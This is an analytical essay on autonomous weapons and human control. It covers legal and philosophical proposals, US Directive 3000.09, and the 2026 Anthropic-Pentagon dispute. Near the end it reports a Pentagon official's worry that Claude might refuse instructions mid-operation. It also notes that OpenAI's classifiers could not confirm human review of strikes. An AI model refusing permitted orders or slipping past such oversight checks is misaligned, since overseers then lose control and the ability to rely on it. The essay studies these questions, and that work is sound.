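Article 36 has called for human control over "individual attacks" since 2013. Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, developed the idea with Roff in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They set four conditions for control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user must have accurate information about the intended result, the weapon and the place of use. A person must act while that information is still current, and be able to intervene in time. Someone must be accountable for what happens.

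The law addresses its duties of precaution to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes infer that people must make the judgements these duties require separately for each attack. They place the duty at the tactical level, where soldiers plan particular engagements, so a general does not control the attacks within a campaign just by approving the campaign.

Roff and Moyes fear that autonomy will gradually stretch the meaning of "attack" until a promise to obey the law requires very little human judgement. One attack may involve several uses of force against several objects, so destroying five tanks on one road in two minutes could easily count as a single attack. But suppose a weapon destroys five tanks in five districts over a month. If that is also one attack, a single order covers it, and the commander can claim to have controlled every attack while knowing almost nothing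 about any of the strikes. If it is five attacks, Roff and Moyes would require a new human order and a new legal judgement before each one.

Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has settled how close together strikes must be, in time or distance, to form one attack. This is a serious problem for their rule, because a commander cannot know when to give a new order without knowing where the last attack ended. The ICRC instead treats each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack, and says that all of them begin when someone activates the weapon. The five tanks destroyed over a month would then be five attacks, but a commander could in theory approve them together by judging every possible strike beforehand, which Roff and Moyes would not allow.

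Their rule may also be too strict for the Phalanx gun, which few people object to. Phalanx could shoot down one missile at midnight and another at dawn without a new order. The law counts defensive violence as an attack too, so this would break the rule unless the whole night's watch were a single attack.

### A strict default with exceptions

The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini think that any single standard of control will be too loose for some weapons and too strict for others. They start from five levels of control, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

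1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions based on what a weapon does, where it operates and how it works. A defensive gun that shoots only at objects might operate at level 4. A weapon sent against targets that people had chosen during planning might operate at level 3, with an operator confirming that nothing relevant had changed. The ability to loiter, swarm or learn would be a reason to keep a weapon at levels 1 and 2. Level 5 would remain prohibited unless the time and area were so small that people could reliably trace each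 choice of target to a human operator.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme differs from the ICRC's mainly in how it treats a weapon that nobody anticipated. The ICRC's rules would allow the weapon if it avoided both bans and stayed within the limits, while Amoroso and Tamburrini's would require a person to choose its targets until states agreed otherwise. Their scheme leaves governments less room for loopholes, but states must agree on every exception, and a government that relies on a particular weapon is unlikely to sign before it has secured an exception for it.

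They support their caution with the history of Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside an area its operator has marked out. An early version worked only in this way, which did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. The RAF apparently found even a brief search in a bounded area unacceptable in that war. This does not show that the same search would be wrong against a column of tanks in an empty desert.

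### The freedom not to shoot

Many opponents of autonomous weapons say that being killed by a machine's decision offends human dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, defend a version of this argument that is meant to hold even if machines obey the law of war better than soldiers do.

They find earlier versions of the argument incomplete. Some writers argue that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, and others that only human reasoning can justify taking one. But people program and deploy the weapon, and, as the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has argued, it is unclear why their decision should count for less than a soldier's. Anyone who appeals to soldiers' compassion must also account for their anger and cruelty.

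Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument instead on soldiers' freedom not to shoot. Their example is George Orwell, who saw an enemy soldier during the Spanish Civil War running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot at him but did not feel like it. The law of war permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters but does not require them to. A soldier may hold back out of pity or on a whim, and the person in the soldier's sights can hope for this. A machine that strikes whatever fits its target profile removes that possibility. Armies that relied on such machines might also use all the force the law allows against every lawful target, which soldiers rarely do.

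One difficulty is that many ordinary weapons also give their users no chance to change their minds. A bomber crew cannot take pity on someone they never see, and nobody can call back an artillery shell. Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that the crew at least chose to bomb that place at that moment. But a commander who sends a swarm into a small field for two minutes makes a fairly similar choice. The commander of a roaming weapon chooses weeks before some of the deaths and knows nothing about the people who will die. Both commanders give up some choice, but the commander of the roaming weapon gives up much more.

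Shany and Shereshevsky's dignity argument requires less than most demands for meaningful human control. It is enough for them that someone in or on the loop keeps the formal ability to refuse, even if that person nearly always defers to a computer. Their argument is therefore compatible with some weapons over which people have very little practical control. Article 36, by contrast, would not accept an operator who presses the button without real awareness.

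The dignity argument applies to any weapon that kills people with nobody in or on the loop, including one that searches only briefly. That seems to include an anti-tank weapon, because the tank's crew have as much dignity as soldiers on foot. Someone who supports the ICRC's ban mainly on grounds of dignity would have to explain why it leaves the crew out. The argument has no force against Phalanx when the gun destroys an unmanned missile, and little against the locked-on drone, whose operator chose the vehicle.

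Shany and Shereshevsky allow that other considerations could outweigh their argument, particularly if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering. They also concede that the argument would be weaker if engineers built weapons that sometimes held back, although that mercy would be programmed too. Their argument is still a good reason to demand strong evidence of humanitarian benefit, especially from anyone who wants to use a weapon like the roaming one.

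### Who could fairly take the blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war cannot be fought justly unless someone can fairly be blamed for wrongful deaths. He thought nobody could fairly be blamed for those caused by a sufficiently autonomous weapon, because the programmer may have warned that it would sometimes choose the wrong targets, the commander does not control which targets it chooses, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

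Miller replies that several people can share full responsibility for one result. His example is a drone strike on a man laying a roadside bomb. A soldier reports the man, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the death. Likewise, leaders who deploy an autonomous weapon are to blame for the wrongful deaths it causes if they know, or should know, that it is unpredictable. Designers and manufacturers who knew about the danger are also to blame. Armed forces can also define people's jobs so that everyone knows beforehand who is responsible for what. Miller suggests that courts might even hold a whole unit criminally liable.

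Miller gives a good answer about moral blame. Baker reaches a similar conclusion by comparison with dogs, but Miller explains better how responsibility can extend beyond the handler. He does less to close the legal gap, because prosecutors could not easily prove intent or knowledge against a commander whose weapon made a bizarre error, and liability for whole units is only a proposal. Crootof would make states pay without proof of fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini think compensation cannot replace criminal trials, because a conviction is also a declaration that a particular person did wrong.

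The moral and legal gaps in responsibility appear at different points along the range. Anyone who releases a roaming weapon for weeks knows that they cannot foresee whom it will kill, so it is easy to call them reckless. But as Roff and Moyes note, international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities. Moral blame is harder to assign when a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon for ten minutes over a field that seems empty, and it mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. Perhaps nobody is at fault in that case, but the same can be true when a well-made shell goes astray, and people do not usually conclude that artillery should be illegal. The responsibility gap is a strong reason to change the criminal law before anyone deploys a roaming weapon, but a weak reason to ban weapons that search briefly under close supervision.

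Miller would still ban weapons that leave people out of the loop, but for a different reason. He argues that only people can act on moral principles, whereas software can follow only physical substitutes for them, such as the colour of a uniform or the distance between two figures. He also finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without a human override. One reason is that jamming can disable an override that works by radio. His ban would cover the original Harpy as well as the roaming weapon.

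Miller would sometimes allow people to be merely on the loop. If many enemy aircraft attacked at once, an operator could not judge each target but could still stop the whole response, and Miller thinks this might be enough where no civilians are present. He also considers a weapon that must react to a single attacker too fast for any informed veto, with civilians nearby. He says using it might be justified if letting the attacker through would kill far more civilians than the strike would. The operator could not fairly be held responsible for that strike, so Miller would assign responsibility to the commanders who decided to deploy the weapon.

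## The case that existing law and commanders' judgment are enough

Opponents of a treaty also think it is enough to hold commanders responsible for the weapons they decide to deploy. In their view, an autonomous weapon is a tool like any other, and the commander who uses it is bound by the law of armed conflict and answers for an unlawful strike. They think engineers and lawyers should examine how much each weapon does by itself between launch and impact, and that a fixed limit on autonomy would only hinder this case-by-case review.

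The political scientist Michael Horowitz is a leading defender of this view. In 2023, the Pentagon office he oversaw rewrote Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons.

### Judgment instead of control

American diplomats told the CCW in 2018 that "appropriate" in the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately flexible, because no single level suits every situation. A Phalanx crew has seconds to react to a missile, while a commander planning a strike on a bridge may have days.

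The choice of "judgment" over "control" reflects a view that the human decision matters more than physical control of the weapon. A gunner with full manual control of a gun can still hit the wrong house, and a pilot can hit the intended target with a missile that no one controls after launch. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot knows about the target only through sensors and computers, and computers then guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful control because the pilot made the decision.

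Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. A flexible standard is useful to an organisation that uses both Phalanx and long-range missiles, but it is very hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to tell when a weapon has failed to meet the standard.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of the directive mainly governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Horowitz told reporters that year that the directive prohibits no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). People often mistake it for a ban, and Lawfare found this misperception even inside the Pentagon. Neither the original directive nor the 2023 version requires a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the revision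 that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

The US Department of Defense has demanding rules on testing. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour and check that the safety features still work after software changes. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department adds that this doesn't mean minimising risk by never attacking anything.

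A weapon must also complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. This requirement resembles the ICRC's proposed limits on duration and area, but it contains no numbers, and the boundary depends on the commander's intentions. A commander who intends a weapon to search a province for a month meets the requirement if the weapon does so reliably.

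The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development. The weapons need a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. At the first review the officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second they must confirm that tests have shown the weapon performs as planned, and that a system is in place to monitor it in service. If developers substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, they may have to repeat the process.

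Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only objects as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by attacking only objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by disrupting their electronics.

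Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

Harpy, the field swarm and the roaming weapon would all need review if the United States wanted to develop them, though Phalanx on a crewed warship would not. None of the three would automatically fail, and reviewers could approve the roaming weapon if they were satisfied with the tests and the legal advice.

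It is hard to know how strict the reviewers are. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2019, seven years after the first version took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. The United States may simply not have been developing any weapon that needed it, but defenders of the process still had no record from those years to cite.

### Rules that officials can change

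The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The requirements described above are those of January 2023, and the update could change any of them.

Trump's memorandum gives only a general idea of what the update should contain. It calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it, but also for faster adoption and fewer barriers. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest update of the definitions.

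The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the new text foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate them now. That would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war and warns them against relying too much on AI. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Because the software in Phalanx can do both, that statement can be true only if "AI" excludes such software.

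If the main safeguard is careful review inside the Pentagon, it depends on the state of the offices that do the reviewing. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's strategy for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts incomplete in April 2026. The GAO also found that the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

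The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). These answers suggest that the monitoring the directive requires may be hard to carry out. They don't show that anyone fielded an autonomous weapon improperly, because the ten projects included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

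Congress could make some of these rules harder to change. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would put the review process and the requirement for human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to let operators intervene in or end an attack, which the original Harpy does not, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft also largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. It would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check these weapons, but the association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

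British governments have similarly argued that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons and leaves no gap for a treaty to fill. They have also promised, as a matter of policy, that people will remain involved in decisions to attack. In June 2026 Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that defence officials were considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

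Officials were only considering the change, but the report shows a weakness in the British position. If existing law has no gap and the government may still drop the rule, the law never required a person to choose each target. The requirement was a promise, which ministers can withdraw much more easily than they can leave a treaty. The official's reason is also military. An enemy's indifference to the law does not make a strike lawful, even though a slower force may well lose to a faster one.

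### The decision to attack comes before launch

Horowitz describes a pilot who fires a radar-guided missile at a place where they believe an enemy radar is located. He admits to Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. Still, it is natural to say that the pilot decided to attack and the missile carried out the decision.

He then describes a loitering munition that flies to an area and examines images one after another until its software recognises a Russian tank. The person who launched it was trained in how it works and knew its limitations, or at least should have known them. Horowitz says that American law and policy require a person to be responsible for any use of force, whether with a bow and arrow or an autonomous weapon. On this view, the munition doesn't decide to attack any more than the missile does.

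This argument is convincing when the strike follows within minutes, but less so when it comes days later. Suppose that on Monday a commander sends a weapon to find tanks in a district that civilians have left. By Thursday some families have come back to feed their animals, and a field hospital has opened next to a row of parked tanks. The weapon strikes the tanks. They are still military objectives, but nobody has weighed their value against the danger to the hospital, and nobody who could call off the strike is watching.

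Defenders of existing law can reasonably reply that the commander had to consider on Monday what might happen by Thursday. If the commander could not foresee it well enough to judge the strike, the launch was already unlawful and no new treaty is needed to forbid it. By the same reasoning, existing law would rarely permit a roaming weapon, because hardly anyone could judge weeks of possible strikes in advance.

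Under this reply, however, each commander must work out alone how long is too long, and a court might correct a mistake only after people had died. States have not always accepted this for other weapons. A soldier who lays a mine also makes a decision that takes effect later, and the ordinary law of war applies to mines too. Yet states added a protocol to the CCW that requires at least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. The United States is a party to it. A camera and good software can probably distinguish targets much better than a pressure plate does, which would justify a longer time limit but not necessarily the absence of one.

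### Horowitz and Scharre's three conditions

Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012. Three years later, he and Horowitz, both sympathetic to the American approach, wrote a primer that carefully tried to define meaningful human control. They feared that without a definition the term would become an "empty platitude".

Horowitz and Scharre found that people wanted meaningful human control for two different reasons. Some saw it as a design principle that helps soldiers obey existing law. Others wanted a separate legal requirement, which could forbid a weapon even if it obeyed every existing rule. Horowitz and Scharre ask the second group what problem would remain if a weapon could already meet the rules on distinction and proportionality, and they identify three possible answers. There might be nobody to hold accountable after a malfunction. People might lose moral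 responsibility for decisions that need moral judgement. A weapon that is lawful when it works might also be unsafe, because it could attack many wrong targets if it failed.

Horowitz and Scharre conclude that control has three essential components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
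3. Designers and testers have made sure that people can control the weapon effectively, and its operators have had proper training.

The first condition rules out the operator Article 36 describes, who presses a button because a computer prompts them to. Roff and Moyes, writing a year later, also required that someone be able to intervene in time. Horowitz and Scharre do not list this as a condition, so a pilot who fires a missile that nobody can recall may still have control. This fits how armed forces already use missiles, which Horowitz and Scharre think any usable definition must do.

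The argument depends mostly on the second condition, and it is unclear exactly where autonomous weapons differ from others. The pilot has a particular radar in mind, while Harpy's crew may know only which types of radar the munition will attack and roughly where they are likely to be. If knowing the type is enough, the second condition would allow even the roaming weapon. If the crew must know something about the particular radar and what is next to it, Harpy would often fail the condition.

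A sensible reading lies between these. It would be enough for operators to know the type of target if they also had good information about the area for as long as the weapon was active. The primer would then be stricter than the directive, because a commander who released a roaming weapon would lack that information even if the weapon did exactly what the commander intended.

### Weapons in service since the 1980s

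Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 armed forces have had autonomous weapons such as Phalanx since the early 1980s, and that radar-guided missiles are about as old. He thinks these weapons are more accurate than what they replaced and generally make civilian casualties less likely. In the Second World War, destroying one compound would have taken a couple of dozen aircraft and tens of thousands of pounds of bombs. Anyone proposing to ban weapons that select their own targets has to explain why ships should give up guns that protect their crews, or why air forces should go back to less accurate weapons.

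This is a strong argument against a broad ban, and it is also a problem for some of the narrower ones. Miller's ban and Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default would both apply to the original Harpy, even though it attacks only radars. The argument is much weaker against the ICRC's proposal, which would probably still allow Phalanx at sea and was never meant to cover every weapon that homes on a target.

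These older weapons have also had narrow tasks, such as shooting down missiles close to a ship or hitting a radar that someone already suspected was there. Forty years of experience with them is good grounds for continuing to use them for such tasks, but it is little evidence for using a weapon that searches a whole region for many kinds of vehicle. A comparison with wartime bombing does not help much either, because an air force that gave up roaming weapons today would not have to return to carpet bombing. It could send a person to choose the target and use a guided weapon to hit it.

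"Accurate" can also mean either that a weapon hits what it aims at or that it aims at the right thing. Horowitz's missile would be perfectly accurate in the first sense if it hit the radar on the roof of a school. Guidance has improved enormously since 1945, making weapons much more likely to hit their targets, but autonomy affects whether they aim at the right ones.

### Fear, anger and fatigue

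Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons calmly and feels compassion. Real soldiers are often frightened, angry or exhausted, and decades of psychological research show how badly people judge danger in such conditions. Heller expects that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law of war better than people do. The philosopher Vincent Müller similarly argues in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016) that the machines would probably reduce suffering in war overall and make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes.

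Heller and Müller are right that a machine needs to be better than soldiers, not perfect. A weapon can wait for a second look because it has no fear of dying, and it will not take revenge for a dead friend. But some war crimes come from orders rather than panic. A soldier ordered to fire on a village may refuse, but a weapon will fire if its commander has loaded the wrong target profile. The fairest comparison is also with a person who makes the final choice with advice from the same cameras and software, rather than with a tired soldier working alone. That combination might do better than either the machine or the soldier, at least when there is time to think.

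Test results alone may not show that a machine is better, because the share of its strikes that are mistakes depends on what is in the area it searches. Suppose a weapon recognises 95 per cent of enemy tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank. On a test range with a thousand of each, it would pick out 950 tanks and one civilian vehicle, so more than 99 per cent of its targets would be correct. Now suppose the same weapon searches a region with ten tanks and 20,000 civilian vehicles, examines each once and has enough munitions to attack everything it picks out. It would strike nine or ten tanks and about twenty civilian vehicles, so about two-thirds of its strikes would be mistakes even though its software had not changed.

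Real wars also differ from test ranges because smoke and mud change what a tank looks like, and the enemy has good reason to hide its tanks and make other things resemble them. The Pentagon's testing rules account for this, but testers can try only the tricks they think of. A high score in a good test is evidence of how a particular weapon performs in similar conditions. That evidence becomes weaker as the weapon is used in new places and as the enemy learns how it works.

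Horowitz thinks armed forces have a strong incentive to get this right because their soldiers' lives depend on weapons that work. He would use autonomous weapons once they are at least as good as existing ones. The incentive works best against failures that soldiers notice, such as a drone that misses a tank or attacks its own side. A commander may never learn that a drone destroyed a farmer's truck thirty kilometres behind the front. Horowitz and Scharre also warned in their primer that the desire for a battlefield advantage could push armed forces to accept less control, especially if they thought their rivals were doing the same.

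## The case for holding back until AI is reliable

Horowitz would use autonomous weapons once they are at least as good as the weapons armed forces already have. Some people accept roughly that condition but think today's AI fails it. They don't object in principle to a machine that selects and attacks targets by itself, and expect to accept one when the technology improves. The American company Anthropic took this position in early 2026, and the Pentagon cut it off from defence work as a result.

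Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that can analyse documents, write software and carry out tasks with little supervision. The Pentagon was already using Claude on its classified networks and wanted permission for "all lawful uses". In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic told a court that it had agreed with two exceptions, one of which was lethal autonomous warfare.

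### What Amodei refused and what he allowed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. He ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, which he considers incompatible with democratic values, and fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets.

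Amodei's objection to the weapons was mostly practical. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to run them. Such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement that trained soldiers show every day, and the safeguards they would need did not exist. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

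He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and he was content for the military to use Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

Amodei's "fully autonomous" seems narrower than the Pentagon's "autonomous", because it appears to leave out weapons with a person on the loop. Anthropic likewise told the court that it had not developed Claude for lethal warfare "without human oversight". But neither Amodei nor Anthropic says in these texts how much oversight would be enough.

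Anthropic's evidence also concerns only language models. The company told the court that it had never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, that models like Claude sometimes state falsehoods confidently, and that the same prompt can produce different answers. None of this is evidence against Phalanx or Harpy, which have selected their own targets for decades without a language model.

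A lack of testing is a good reason not to sell a product for a lethal task, but it isn't the same as a failed test. Dozens of scientists and researchers at Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google wrote to the court in support, stating that existing AI cannot "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. Their letter isn't a test result either, but they had little commercial reason to help Anthropic, apart from Google's investment in it.

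### The hypersonic missile and the drone swarm

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found 25 pages of things he couldn't do under Anthropic's terms, including planning missile strikes. He put a series of scenarios to the company during three months of negotiations.

In one scenario, hypersonic missiles are approaching and the United States has 90 seconds to respond. In a version Michael described on a podcast, All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese missile releases decoys, and an interceptor in space has to find the real warhead. No person could react in time or tell the warhead from the decoys by eye. In another scenario, hundreds of enemy drones descend at night on a base where soldiers are sleeping, and an AI-controlled laser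 shoots them down.

According to Michael, Anthropic offered an exception for each case, which convinced him the approach was hopeless. He said in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* that he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years, or list every exception that a department of three million people would need. He therefore asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, leaving Congress and the Pentagon's own policies to set the limits.

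The two sides disagree about how the exceptions would have worked. Michael says Anthropic told him to call whenever he needed one, and that 20 people in the room could confirm it. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesman called a similar account "patently false" and said every draft contract had allowed missile defence and similar uses. No call would have been needed under the terms Anthropic describes, whereas the exception Michael describes would have been useless because nobody can negotiate by telephone during a 90-second attack.

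Directive 3000.09 also relies on exceptions, so Michael can't be objecting to exceptions as such. But the Pentagon controls the directive's exceptions, whereas it would need a supplier's consent to add one to a contract. Michael's argument is stronger for weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Under Anthropic's terms, the military would need the company's agreement to use a new kind of fully autonomous weapon, however urgently it needed the weapon. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, governments would similarly need the agreement of other states.

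In the scenarios for which Anthropic made exceptions, the targets are missiles and drones, the search lasts seconds or minutes, and the shooting happens in space or above a military base. Michael judges risk in much the same way. He told All-In that he would be fairly comfortable with mistakes by a laser aimed at drones, but would accept less risk in a densely populated area. He also said that AI was "certainly not there" yet, and that the Pentagon would not consider a system ready for use if it posed a real risk to civilians.

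In March 2026, both men would apparently have allowed the laser, and neither would have sent a machine to hunt people through a city on its own. They disagreed about the cases in between and about who should decide them. For example, Michael wants more autonomy for swarms of armed drones. None of the exceptions he described would cover an American swarm sent to find targets on the ground without supervision.

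Michael also feared that Anthropic might withdraw its software, or that Claude might refuse an instruction, in the middle of a military operation. He was worried because, he says, an Anthropic executive had asked the contractor Palantir whether Claude was used in the January raid in which US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denies expressing any concern about the raid, and told the court that its policy gave it no means of overseeing or interfering with military operations. Still, a commander needs to know that a model will work when soldiers' lives depend on it, and a model can fail by refusing an instruction as well as by choosing the wrong target.

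In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had previously kept for firms linked to foreign adversaries. A California court ruled in August that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another made under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

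Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much wider than the two Anthropic says it insisted on.

### What OpenAI's contract leaves open

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's talks collapsed. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists as a red line any use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language OpenAI published is weaker, because it bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

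This prohibition applies only where some other rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, so the Pentagon could argue that its policy does not require human control of a particular weapon that has passed review. If no law required it either, the prohibition would not apply. Anthropic's exclusion would have applied whatever the law allowed.

The word "independently" is more open to interpretation. A model might rank the targets and plan the attack while simpler software on each drone makes the final choice, and it isn't clear that the model would then be directing the drones independently. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes drones in Ukraine that already divide the work similarly, with a small vision program on board and other computing in the cloud.

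It is also unclear what happens if the rules change. OpenAI says its contract locks in the laws and policies on autonomous weapons as they stood when it was signed. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published language does not appear to do this. The wording gives them some support. The contract cites the directive by its date, January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to law and policy without a date. This matters because President Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

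Besides this wording, OpenAI relies on running the model on cloud servers, keeping its own safety software in place and having security-cleared staff work with the government. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which the deal doesn't allow. That restriction is a real obstacle where an enemy is jamming radio links, but where the link holds, a model in a distant data centre could direct a drone without any person taking part. OpenAI also uses classifiers, programs that check for forbidden uses, but a source cited by Transformer says these could not confirm that a person had reviewed a strike.

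### How reliable, and at what

Amodei did not say how reliable AI would have to be. He compared it with professional soldiers, whereas Horowitz compares autonomous weapons with existing weapons. A host of All-In suggested that the machine should be far better than a person, a stricter test borrowed from self-driving cars. Michael did not know when AI would reach that point. The choice of comparison matters because a weapon could harm fewer civilians than artillery does and still make more mistakes than a soldier looking at the same video.

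The acceptable error rate also depends on how much harm an error does. A laser that fires at a decoy wastes a shot, but even the sky over a base may contain friendly or civilian aircraft. Michael mentioned a Kuwaiti aircraft that hit an American one by mistake. He argued that better identification could prevent such accidents, and it might. The accident also shows why testers would need to measure both how many missiles a defensive weapon stops and how often it fires at the wrong aircraft.

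Anthropic's exceptions suggest that it was weighing these downsides too. The company had not tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, so it presumably had little direct evidence that Claude would be good at shooting down missiles. Trying an unproven defence is still reasonable if the alternative is to be hit. That reasoning wouldn't justify an unproven weapon that searches a town for people, because the commander could choose not to send it.

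Testers would have to try the whole weapon, not just the model, in conditions like those in which soldiers would use it. Transformer draws a comparison with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Waymo spent years collecting data from millions of miles of driving and testing its cars under human supervision, and the cars still work only in limited, carefully mapped places. Waymo could also test them on the streets where they would later carry passengers. An army usually can't test a weapon in the enemy's towns, and enemy soldiers, unlike other drivers, may disguise themselves to confuse it.

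Testing reliability would also require many trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in a thousand decisions, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without such an error. The result would apply to one version of the software, and a new model could behave differently. A laser defending a base is much easier to test than a weapon that must tell fighters from farmers, because it deals with fewer kinds of object against a simpler background. Even a good result would not automatically apply to a wider search.

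AI will therefore probably become reliable enough for some tasks long before others, so a single date for lifting the restriction would make little sense. Amodei's claim was about the systems of February 2026, and AI has been improving quickly. But he named no test that would change his mind, so Anthropic could declare its condition met when that suited the business, or keep asking for more evidence indefinitely.

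In the long run, his view is also the most permissive of the arguments for restraint. If AI became reliable enough, he might accept a roaming weapon. Greater reliability would not answer Shany and Shereshevsky's objection that the machine has no freedom to spare anyone, or the objection that a commander who releases a weapon over a whole region for weeks knows too little about what is there.

### Supplier, Pentagon or Congress

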